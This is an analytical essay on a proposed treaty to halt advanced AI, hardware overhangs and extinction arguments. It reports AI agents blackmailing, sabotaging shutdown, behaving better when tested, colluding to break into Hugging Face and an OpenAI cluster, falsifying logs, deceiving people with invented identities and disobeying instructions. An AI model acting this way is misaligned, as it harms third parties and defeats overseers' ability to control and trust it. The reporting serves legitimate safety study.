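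The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues, which Scher and colleagues cite. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a likely range of five to fourteen months. Across that range, the compute needed falls between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year, so the hundredfold saving would take from just under three years to nearly eight. The study's data end in 2023, before developers began to rely heavily on models that reason at length, so the current rate could lie outside the range. A sixfold rate is slightly above the range, but is not far-fetched if AI systems take over part of the research.

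The limit on unmonitored chips would weaken in the same way. With a threefold improvement each year, the limit of sixteen H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, and to a fifth of one chip after four, to give the same protection. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so by then inspectors would have to monitor ordinary people's machines. The authors doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

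Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Another invention of that kind during the halt could undermine the thresholds with little warning. An approach to AI that needed few chips would be a bigger problem, because the rest of the treaty depends on counting chips.

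Article VIII therefore restricts four kinds of research: better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across scattered sites, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to make those chips. The technical body would classify each project as controlled, which means governments monitor it, or prohibited. The prohibition covers funding, teaching and publishing as well as laboratory work. The authors cite the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. Under that act, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it. They acknowledge that American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional.

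The calculation shows that a long halt needs some restriction on research, but not that the restriction would work. Inspectors cannot track ideas the way they count chips, and the paper acknowledges that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers with commonly available hardware. If the ban on research only slowed progress from threefold to 1.8-fold a year, the ceiling would last nearly eight years instead of four, and the technical body would still have to keep lowering it.

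### Enforcement, adoption and exit

If the Council found that a member had broken the agreement, it could impose extra monitoring, require the member to give up chips or call for sanctions. Under Article XII, a member with credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the coalition, was trying to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, it would first have to try milder measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It would have to publish its reasons, stop once the threat had ended and take no territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the action.

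The proposal bases this power on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, interpreted to allow pre-emptive action. The ordinary reading of the article does not allow this. The examples given, which include the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, show that states sometimes use force against a dangerous technology, but not that the law permits it.

A member could withdraw with twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and afterwards it would still be subject to Protective Actions. The authors concede that these barriers may fail. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions.

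MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all this at once. In the draft's illustrative timetable, the United States and China first declare that they will not use AI to attack power grids, hospitals or other critical infrastructure, and begin to track chips at home. They then open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most powerful systems and warn each other of large training runs. Next they negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. The full treaty is the fourth step, followed by a period of safety research and then the careful development of superintelligence.

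The treaty itself has no end date. In their report, the authors suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- researchers have a record, over several years, of solving alignment problems;
- experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- governments can prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous systems;
- a single, globally monitored project carries out further development with caution.

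Governments could add other conditions, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment. These conditions are more precise than the "broad scientific consensus" of the 2025 statement, and the draft includes a body that could decide when states had met them. But they appear in the report, not in the articles, so they would not be legally binding. Under the treaty, the halt would end when the Council agreed to end it, and either founder could prolong it by refusing.

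### Would decades be too long?

The treaty's drafters think the halt might have to last decades. Each extra year would delay any benefits of more capable general models. It might also delay the safety research that is supposed to end the halt, since researchers study alignment by experimenting on capable models and can use them as assistants.

Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how difficult alignment is, so governments should prepare for a long halt and shorten it if alignment research goes well. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but doubt it would be enough. Governments would also need time to deal with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. Some AI companies hope to speed up alignment research by having AI systems do it. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may not be capable enough, and that researchers may have no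 good reason to trust those that are.

This is a good argument for a treaty that can last for decades, but it doesn't show that the treaty will have to last that long. A year without stronger models would give researchers more time but leave them with weaker models to study, and the paper includes no estimate of which effect is larger. The exemption for safety testing would help only in part, because the research ban would still cover a new safety method that also made models much more capable.

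### Computing power built up during the halt

Chips might keep improving and accumulating while training was limited. When the limits ended, developers could use all of them at once, and AI might advance suddenly. People who write about AI call this build-up a "hardware overhang".

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay from a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, quantifies the problem for a different plan, under which chip production would continue to grow during a pause in software. The world's stock of computing power would be about a hundred times larger after three years and about ten thousand times larger after ten. The plan's designers estimate that each tenfold increase would make a runaway cycle of AI improving AI about five times faster. A cycle that would have taken a year would therefore take about two weeks if the deal collapsed after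 three years, and less than a day if it collapsed after ten. These times illustrate the danger rather than predict it, because the fivefold estimate concerns a process that nobody has observed.

Forethought also argues that build-up matters little to someone who thinks an unrestrained race would almost certainly kill everyone, because a faster race adds hardly any risk. Build-up matters much more if the risk is about 10 percent and a shortage of chips would otherwise keep progress slow. This complicates MIRI's argument that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify the treaty.

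The draft treaty would partly limit the build-up of chips and unused ideas during a halt. Under Article VI, the Council may cap yearly chip production at a level that replaces old chips and allows modest growth. If output stayed constant and chips lasted five years, the world's stock would level off at five years' output instead of multiplying. The ban on designing better chips would keep new chips from being much more powerful than old ones, and the ban on research into training methods would leave developers with fewer unused ideas to apply when the halt ended.

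But the cap is optional, and the paper justifies it as a way to stop a member from racing ahead after leaving the treaty. It does not discuss a jump at the end of the halt. If the halt ended in an orderly way, the Council could avoid a jump by raising the ceiling in small steps, but a collapse would be dangerous because nobody would control the pace. The paper's only answer to that danger is that strong monitoring and a willingness to enforce the treaty should deter any member from breaking out. It considers a stricter treaty that would close the chip industry and scrap existing chips, so that a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild, but rejects it because it would also end the safe uses of present AI.

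The historical evidence on overhangs is thin. The online essay *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* found none. That is mildly reassuring, but few technologies have been frozen by law while their main ingredient became cheaper. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that a failed pause can leave the world with more chips and less political will than before, although even a simple slowdown is probably better than nothing. The draft would be stronger if the cap on chip production were compulsory from the start.

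### Two governments in charge

The agreement would bypass the United Nations. The Council could amend the treaty by consensus among its members, and the change would bind every other party. A state that objected could leave only after giving up its large chip clusters.

The two founders would also face weaker checks than other countries. A short-notice inspection of a suspected site needs the Council's consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. A country such as Kenya or Brazil could not refuse an inspection that both founders wanted. To restrain each other, the founders would have to rely on their own intelligence services or, ultimately, on the threat of Protective Actions.

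Scher and colleagues argue that the arrangement is realistic because most frontier AI comes from the two countries, no agreement could work without them, and a small Council can act quickly when the technology changes. The Council could admit more members, invite other governments to its debates and hold a review conference every three years. Every party would also have a representative in the division that classifies research. Abecassis compares the coalition to the defensive military alliances that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

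These answers explain why the two governments must agree, but not why the others should have no vote. The paper does not address the charge that the treaty bypasses the UN, which it mentions mainly as a place to appeal for action before using force. Going through the Security Council would still require American and Chinese consent, but the two countries would also have to persuade other states. The earlier proposal in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* drew on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which have nearly universal membership, and cited the UN Secretary-General's support for an AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Such an agency would give smaller states more say, but would probably make decisions more slowly.

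### A rival plan that continues to build

Forethought was criticising *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2026. The group includes the researcher Thomas Larsen and is known for an earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. Like MIRI's draft, Plan A rests on a deal between the United States and China, but it aims to reach superintelligence safely under joint supervision, whereas MIRI's draft would first halt progress for as long as safety required.

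From about 2030, Plan A would pause improvements in software but let computing power grow, so AI would become more capable mainly by getting larger. Companies could study new algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. Forethought accepts that this has a safety advantage, because developers could run very large models whose reasoning people can read instead of smaller ones whose reasoning no one can follow.

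The drawback is the build-up of chips. Plan A would address this by placing each country's computing power within its rival's reach. Nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia and China's would be in Canada, and each side's chips would stop working unless the other sent a regular coded message. If one country cheated, the other would destroy the cheater's data centres.

Forethought doubts that a government would carry out this threat. A country that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own in return, which would do enormous and immediate damage to its economy, and the cheating country might already have copied its best models elsewhere. Nuclear deterrence uses the same fear of retaliation to prevent strikes, whereas this threat depends on a government being willing to strike. A few days of hesitation could be enough for the cheating side to win. The essay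 proposes the reverse order, in which governments first freeze the building of chips and data centres and let software improve slowly. They could later switch to building more chips if they learned that this was safer, whereas few would agree to demolish data centres they already had.

That alternative would limit hardware as MIRI's draft does but allow some of the research that MIRI would prohibit. It would suit governments that think safety research needs stronger models, but it would be a poor choice if alignment is as hard as MIRI believes, because more capable systems would keep appearing. Secret projects could also benefit from the permitted progress, because software is easier to steal or copy than a building full of chips.

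According to Forethought, Plan A would let China nearly catch up with the United States in computing power and fully catch up in algorithms, and China would be in a much stronger position if the deal failed. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft would also give up the American lead, but it would do so by holding both countries near their present level.

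## The fear of human destruction, tested against experiments and incidents

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would be out of proportion to any danger much smaller than human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares make the fullest case that AI poses that danger in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument has five steps.

1. Training produces behaviour that nobody wrote by hand.
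2. Systems that can do long and difficult tasks pursue goals.
3. Those goals may differ from the ones their makers intended.
4. People could not correct or stop a system far more capable than themselves.
5. The first serious failure may therefore be final.

Hardly anyone disputes step 1, since it describes how machine learning works. In support of step 2, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that companies train AI on long tasks and reward it for getting past obstacles. A system that has learned to do this behaves as if it wants the result, whether or not it experiences wanting.

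Step 3 rests on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and a taste for sugar helped when food was scarce. People who inherited that taste now buy calorie-free sweeteners, and many use contraception. A model trained to be helpful might likewise acquire tendencies that produce helpful answers during training but different behaviour in new conditions.

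Step 4 depends on the fact that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and impossible to reach after a shutdown. Even a system with an innocent-sounding goal would have a reason to resist correction, and to cooperate until resistance was likely to succeed. People might die because it used the land, energy or materials they needed, even if it hated no one. Engineers usually learn from collapsed bridges and crashed aircraft, but nobody would be left to learn from a failure of this kind.

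Yudkowsky and Soares think human extinction is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Bengio and Hinton hold weaker versions of the argument. Bengio thinks the danger comes from AI that pursues goals, and that developers can build AI that doesn't. In 2025 he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build a "Scientist AI" that would answer questions and assess risks without acting in the world. Hinton expects capable systems to seek more control because control helps with most tasks, but he thinks humanity will probably survive.

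Modest disagreements about each step produce large disagreements about the conclusion. Someone who accepts step 1 and gives each of the four later steps an 80 percent chance if the earlier ones hold arrives at about a 41 percent chance that the conclusion is true (0.8⁴). At 50 percent per step, the chance is about 6 percent.

### What the sceptics deny

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Bengio and Hinton, but disagrees with both. He argues that language models learn mostly from text and lack a working model of the physical world, so enlarging them will not produce the far more capable system that step 4 assumes. He also rejects step 3, because he thinks the urge to dominate comes from our history as social animals, not from intelligence, and that engineers will give future machines objectives with built-in limits. On step 5, he expects safety to improve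 gradually through testing and redesign, as it did with jet engines.

The point about domination misses part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, which requires only that control be useful to a system. LeCun's built-in limits are also part of a design that today's leading developers do not use. His doubt about language models is harder to judge, because they have advanced quickly but nobody has shown that they can reach superintelligence.

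In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They deny step 4, arguing that even a very capable system has only the power its access allows, and that people can restrict that access with limited permissions, monitoring, audits and automatic cut-offs. They deny step 5, arguing that a system that badly misread its instructions would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones. They prefer making society resilient to strictly limiting who may build AI, which they argue would concentrate it in a few hands and create new dangers.

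Their view depends on people being careful about what they connect AI to. The 2026 incidents directly test this assumption because they happened inside the organisations with the most reason to be careful.

### Laboratory tests

In 2025 several groups placed AI models in situations where misbehaviour would help them finish a task. Anthropic's study *Agentic Misalignment* put sixteen models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies. In one scenario the model read that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. The researchers deliberately left the models few other options, so these figures do not predict how often a model would attempt blackmail in a real office.

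Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that a script would shut down the computer before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When explicitly told to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. Palisade suggested that training had rewarded the model for getting past obstacles more than for following instructions. This explanation would fit step 2 without the model having any fear of being switched off.

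A further difficulty is that models can often tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In the blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in 55 percent of the runs in which its written reasoning treated the situation as real, and in under 7 percent of those in which it treated the situation as a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained o3 to avoid covert actions such as hiding information or secretly breaking rules. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent across 26 kinds of test. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness by itself made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the laboratory.

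In 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested models for cheating, which it defines as reaching a goal by unintended or unauthorised means. Every model it tested tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, and often did not mention it in their chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts. This matters for the incidents below because investigators rely heavily on that text to judge motive.

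### The break-in at Hugging Face

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to measure how well its models could attack software. It ran them on isolated virtual computers without internet access, intended each to work alone, and left out many of the safeguards in its customer products.

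The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, some of which were impossible by mistake. Agents that got stuck found a way to leave messages for each other in an internal store of software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93 percent of the tasks they discussed there came from the unsolved 198.

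OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. Their 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

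The attack began on 11 July. Over the next few days, the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained limited private data and internal passwords. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported a break-in. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using a similar message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what it meant.

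Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Agents had already worked out the hidden data by a shortcut, but they had also read a paper about the test and wrote that the scorer would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions online, though it also describes their preoccupation with the scorer. A month earlier, Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical account, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do. All three accounts trace the attack to the test, and none describes a wish to harm Hugging Face or escape from OpenAI. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the extra check that the agents were trying to get past, so the attack did not improve their scores.

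Some of the agents' conduct is more worrying than that motive suggests. They researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. In about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, they succeeded in part, always on a small scale. One agent wrote that it should not harm real systems and paused, but carried on after another agent told it to go ahead. Other agents called the attack unethical and refused to take part.

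The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report, but they write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. The evidence is stronger for the number of agents involved and the sequence of events than for the motive, which the investigators inferred largely from those agents' written reasoning.

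### The breaches that Anthropic and AISI found

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. In 141,006 test runs it found three cases, across six runs, in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The models were doing a similar hacking exercise and had been told it was a simulation without internet access. The machines were connected to the internet because Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests had misunderstood each other. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three models reacted differently.

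Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs of that exercise, the model wrote that the system was real but continued. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it in the roughly one hour it was available. The model had written that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but reasoned that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. The third model, which Anthropic had not released, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

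Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, and saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. That is a fair description of a model that acted on false information, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model had recognised its mistake. Anthropic is judging its own product, though it is planning a METR review. It later used Claude to review a much larger set of records, 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access. It now counts four incidents and found no others as serious.

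In the same month, the British institute had an incident of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

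AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Mistakes in some of the instructions also made the task look impossible without breaking the rules. But agents misbehaved even in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly. OpenAI notes that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as out of scope. AISI had therefore told the agents about some limits, though it had not told them to avoid deceiving people.

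Agents have also reportedly exceeded their instructions in settings other than attacks on software. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. Cross's *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in October that its agents had sent a false murder tip to police in Philadelphia and submitted a federal form after being told not to.

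In November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though the agent never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports OpenAI's tentative explanation that the behaviour may have come from training models to resist hidden malicious instructions. If so, a safety measure caused a fault that nobody intended, which is a clear example of step 1.

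### Whether newer models behave better

The case for step 3 would be weaker if models misbehaved less often as they became more capable. Of the three Anthropic models involved, only the newest stopped when it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases.

In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, OpenAI found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour in its model Astra as in GPT-5.6 Sol. But when AISI then simulated the summer's incidents, with no risk to real people or companies, it found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on outside software more often than earlier OpenAI models. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, reports that Astra also invented identities to deceive developers.

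Both results can be right, because most programming tasks can be finished honestly, whereas AISI chose a difficult hacking problem that tempts a model to go out of bounds. Greater skill may also have let Astra complete attacks that earlier models could not finish, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that Astra was more inclined to try. In remarks that Transformer quotes, Greenblatt said he found it discouraging that specific kinds of misbehaviour had dropped from a high rate to almost none, because this suggested "papering over" particular faults while the drives behind them remained.

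OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what it can conclude from its own results. If a model behaves well mainly when it recognises a test, better scores are weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Researchers would learn more by testing models in situations unlike any in training and by examining their internal calculations, which a model cannot edit as easily as its written reasoning.

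### How far the incidents support the argument

The incidents strongly support step 1. They also support a limited version of step 2, since agents pursued an assigned result for days, despite obstacles that should have stopped them. The evidence for step 3 is mixed. The agents' aims differed from what their makers wanted, but only in that the agents aimed to pass a test and their makers wanted them to pass it honestly. The reports describe no aim that outlasted the task, and none of the agents sought to harm humanity.

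The test conditions explain part of this behaviour. OpenAI set impossible tasks, Anthropic gave its models false information, and AISI gave agents internet access without their usual filters. These mistakes limit what we can learn from the cases about ordinary use. The cases are still relevant because people will keep making mistakes, and a safe system has to stay within its limits even when people set them up imperfectly.

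None of the incidents comes close to establishing step 4. In September the UN's scientific panel on AI defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Stuart Russell, who signed the 2023 open letter, told the Hindustan Times summit that such events are already happening, and cited OpenAI's loss of part of its computing infrastructure. He has a good case under the panel's definition for those days in July, when OpenAI was not constraining its agents because it did not know what they were doing. But once staff noticed, they could stop the runs, cut off access and quarantine the model. Anthropic found that none of its models had tried to copy itself elsewhere or deliberately escape, and AISI's agents did not try to break out of their isolated machines.

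To destroy humanity, a system would also have to keep its aims from one task to the next, survive an attempt to switch it off, and have some physical means of killing people who were trying to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody needs to predict the means, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing the winning moves. The comparison shows why failing to imagine a method is poor reassurance, but not that a method exists. A chess player has a fixed set of legal moves and sees the whole board, while a machine in the physical world would have to run experiments, obtain materials and wait for things to be built.

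The events of July partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. OpenAI found that using its normal product set-up could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and that the monitoring it already used elsewhere would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. These are the ordinary precautions Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. However, OpenAI already had them and had not applied them to its most dangerous tests. The outcome at AISI also depended on one alert maintainer, and the institute describes the margin between failure and success in several cases as narrow. Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance that organisations act carefully when mistakes are expensive looks weaker after these events.

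### Proof that would come too late

Supporters of a ban reply that proof of step 4 would arrive only with the disaster. They argue that weak systems misbehave visibly, while a more capable system would have a reason to hide its intentions until it could win. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The falsified records and the evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test make concealment more than a theoretical worry.

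The reply refutes the argument that AI must be safe because it has not yet killed everyone, but it cannot show how likely the disaster is. If misbehaviour counts as a warning and good behaviour counts as concealment, no result could count against the theory. A fair test needs predictions that could fail. If the theory is right, fixes for one kind of misbehaviour should keep failing in new situations, and weaker overseers should find it harder to detect deception as models improve. Greenblatt's comments and AISI's results on Astra are some evidence for the theory, while the stronger monitoring at OpenAI is some evidence against it. Neither is decisive, and much of the evidence comes from hacking exercises.

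Governments often act before they have proof when the possible harm is irreversible. But precaution needs a limit, or it would justify banning anything for which someone can describe a catastrophe. The incidents provide a partial limit, because they involved general-purpose agents near the frontier, with tools, time and access to other computers. A spam filter or a program that reads medical scans has none of these, and nobody has explained how one could resist a shutdown. The worry that proof will come too late can therefore justify restricting the most capable general systems and the conditions in which companies test them, but it gives no reason to forbid the creation of all AI.

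## What surveys of experts and the public show

People who argue over a ban often turn to researchers' estimates of how likely a disaster is, because the incidents of 2026 do not show this. The best-known estimates come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published the latest survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, well before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

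AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published in 2023 in six leading journals and conferences. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (10 percent) and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. It asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023. The mean was 18.3 percent, because a minority gave much higher figures. The question also covers outcomes in which people survive under the permanent control of machines.

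Researchers disagree widely. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the 2023 round, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. Individual estimates in that round ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

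Some of the effects of question wording are illogical. In 2023 AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to different versions of a question. The median was 5 percent for a catastrophe caused by AI in general, but 10 percent for one caused by people's inability to control AI, even though the general category includes the narrower one. In 2024 respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098. People with settled views would not give answers this far apart, so the estimates are rough impressions.

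Many respondents to the AI Impacts survey were concerned about catastrophe, but they did not agree on whether to slow AI development. Asked which worldwide pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose a faster pace, 34 percent a slower one, and 29 percent the current one. If the same mix of people answered both questions, at least one respondent in six gave catastrophe a 10 percent chance or more but did not prefer a slower pace. Some of them may expect large benefits, or think that safety research will help more than delay. Seventy-two percent of respondents supported more safety research.

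### Who answers these surveys

Nine in ten invitations went unanswered, and worried researchers may have replied more often. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, illustrated the possible effect in the online discussion *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. If 40 percent of respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more, but worried researchers were three times as likely to reply, the true share would be about 20 percent. The same assumption would reduce the 51 percent in the 2024 round to about 26 percent.

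Katja Grace, who leads the survey, doubts that the bias is so large. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she notes that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and that about 95 percent of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5 percent, as everyone else. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave higher estimates but replied less often than average, which would make the overall result too low. These are good answers for 2023, but the response rate has since fallen from 15 to 10 percent, which leaves more room for bias.

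Some researchers decline to take part because they object to the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, did so in 2023. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes him as saying that many questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task. Grace's informal poll suggested that perhaps a tenth of non-respondents decline because of their opinions. If all of them would have put the risk near zero, and the other non-respondents resembled those who replied, the 51 percent would fall only to about 46. Dietterich's criticism therefore gives more reason to distrust the exact figures than to conclude that few researchers are worried.

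### Other expert estimates

Survey results vary with the experts chosen and the risks they are asked about. Portfolio cites a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. Both results can be true, since someone may consider extinction possible and still worry more about a more likely harm. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 percent thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with the wrong goals. Views of AI's overall effect also depend on who counts as an expert. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 56 percent of American AI experts expected a positive effect over twenty years. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), which compares AI practitioners with the public, found that 33 percent of practitioners took a favourable long-term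 view.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and, for 18 of those risks, estimated at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm within five years if developers and governments continued as usual. The study's examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion in damage. The 10 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about the chance of extinction, although news reports often place it beside estimates of that chance.

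*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of computer scientists, economists and other experts who answer monthly questions about AI for the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute also surveys experienced forecasters and the public, and scores predictions when the outcomes are known. In late spring 2026 it asked about an AI catastrophe that would kill at least 10 percent of the world's population. A Bloomberg article, published in Greek by Insider.gr, draws on these surveys to conclude that AI will probably not kill everyone but that the odds are disturbingly high. Scoring is an advantage over surveys that nobody can check, but skill at forecasting the next few years may not carry over to an unprecedented event. The median expert on the panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do, which weakens the case for an immediate pause.

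In September 2026, several researchers at leading companies gave estimates. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. In interviews that Palisade Research published, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 percent, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about half. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and concedes that they are not representative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10 percent within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". He added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, as International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports, but some headlines and articles left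 this out.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10.0 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The models learned from text that people wrote, including discussions of these surveys, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

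### Public support for a pause

Pollsters repeatedly surveyed the public in September 2026, when warnings from AI researchers and Dario Amodei's call for slower development were in the news. The widest poll, which Public First conducted for Politico on 13–15 September, covered 12,407 adults in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. Respondents chose whether developers should pause to reduce the risks, because AI is already good enough, or continue, because more powerful AI would bring significant benefits.

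In all six countries surveyed, more respondents preferred a pause in AI development than preferred to continue. Support for a pause ranged from 45 percent in Germany to 51 percent in Britain, while between 31 and 40 percent preferred to continue, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*. Support for a pause passed half only in Britain and Canada, and by less than the 2.2-point margin of error, although Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* calls the result a majority for a pause. In several of the countries, most respondents also accepted that their country might fall behind in AI for the sake of a safer approach.

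About 650 million people live in these six countries, roughly 8 percent of the world's population, and none of the six is a developing country. The poll is therefore weak evidence of what people worldwide want from the United Nations. It did not cover China, whose consent a ban would need, or poorer countries, where people may be more afraid of missing out on AI.

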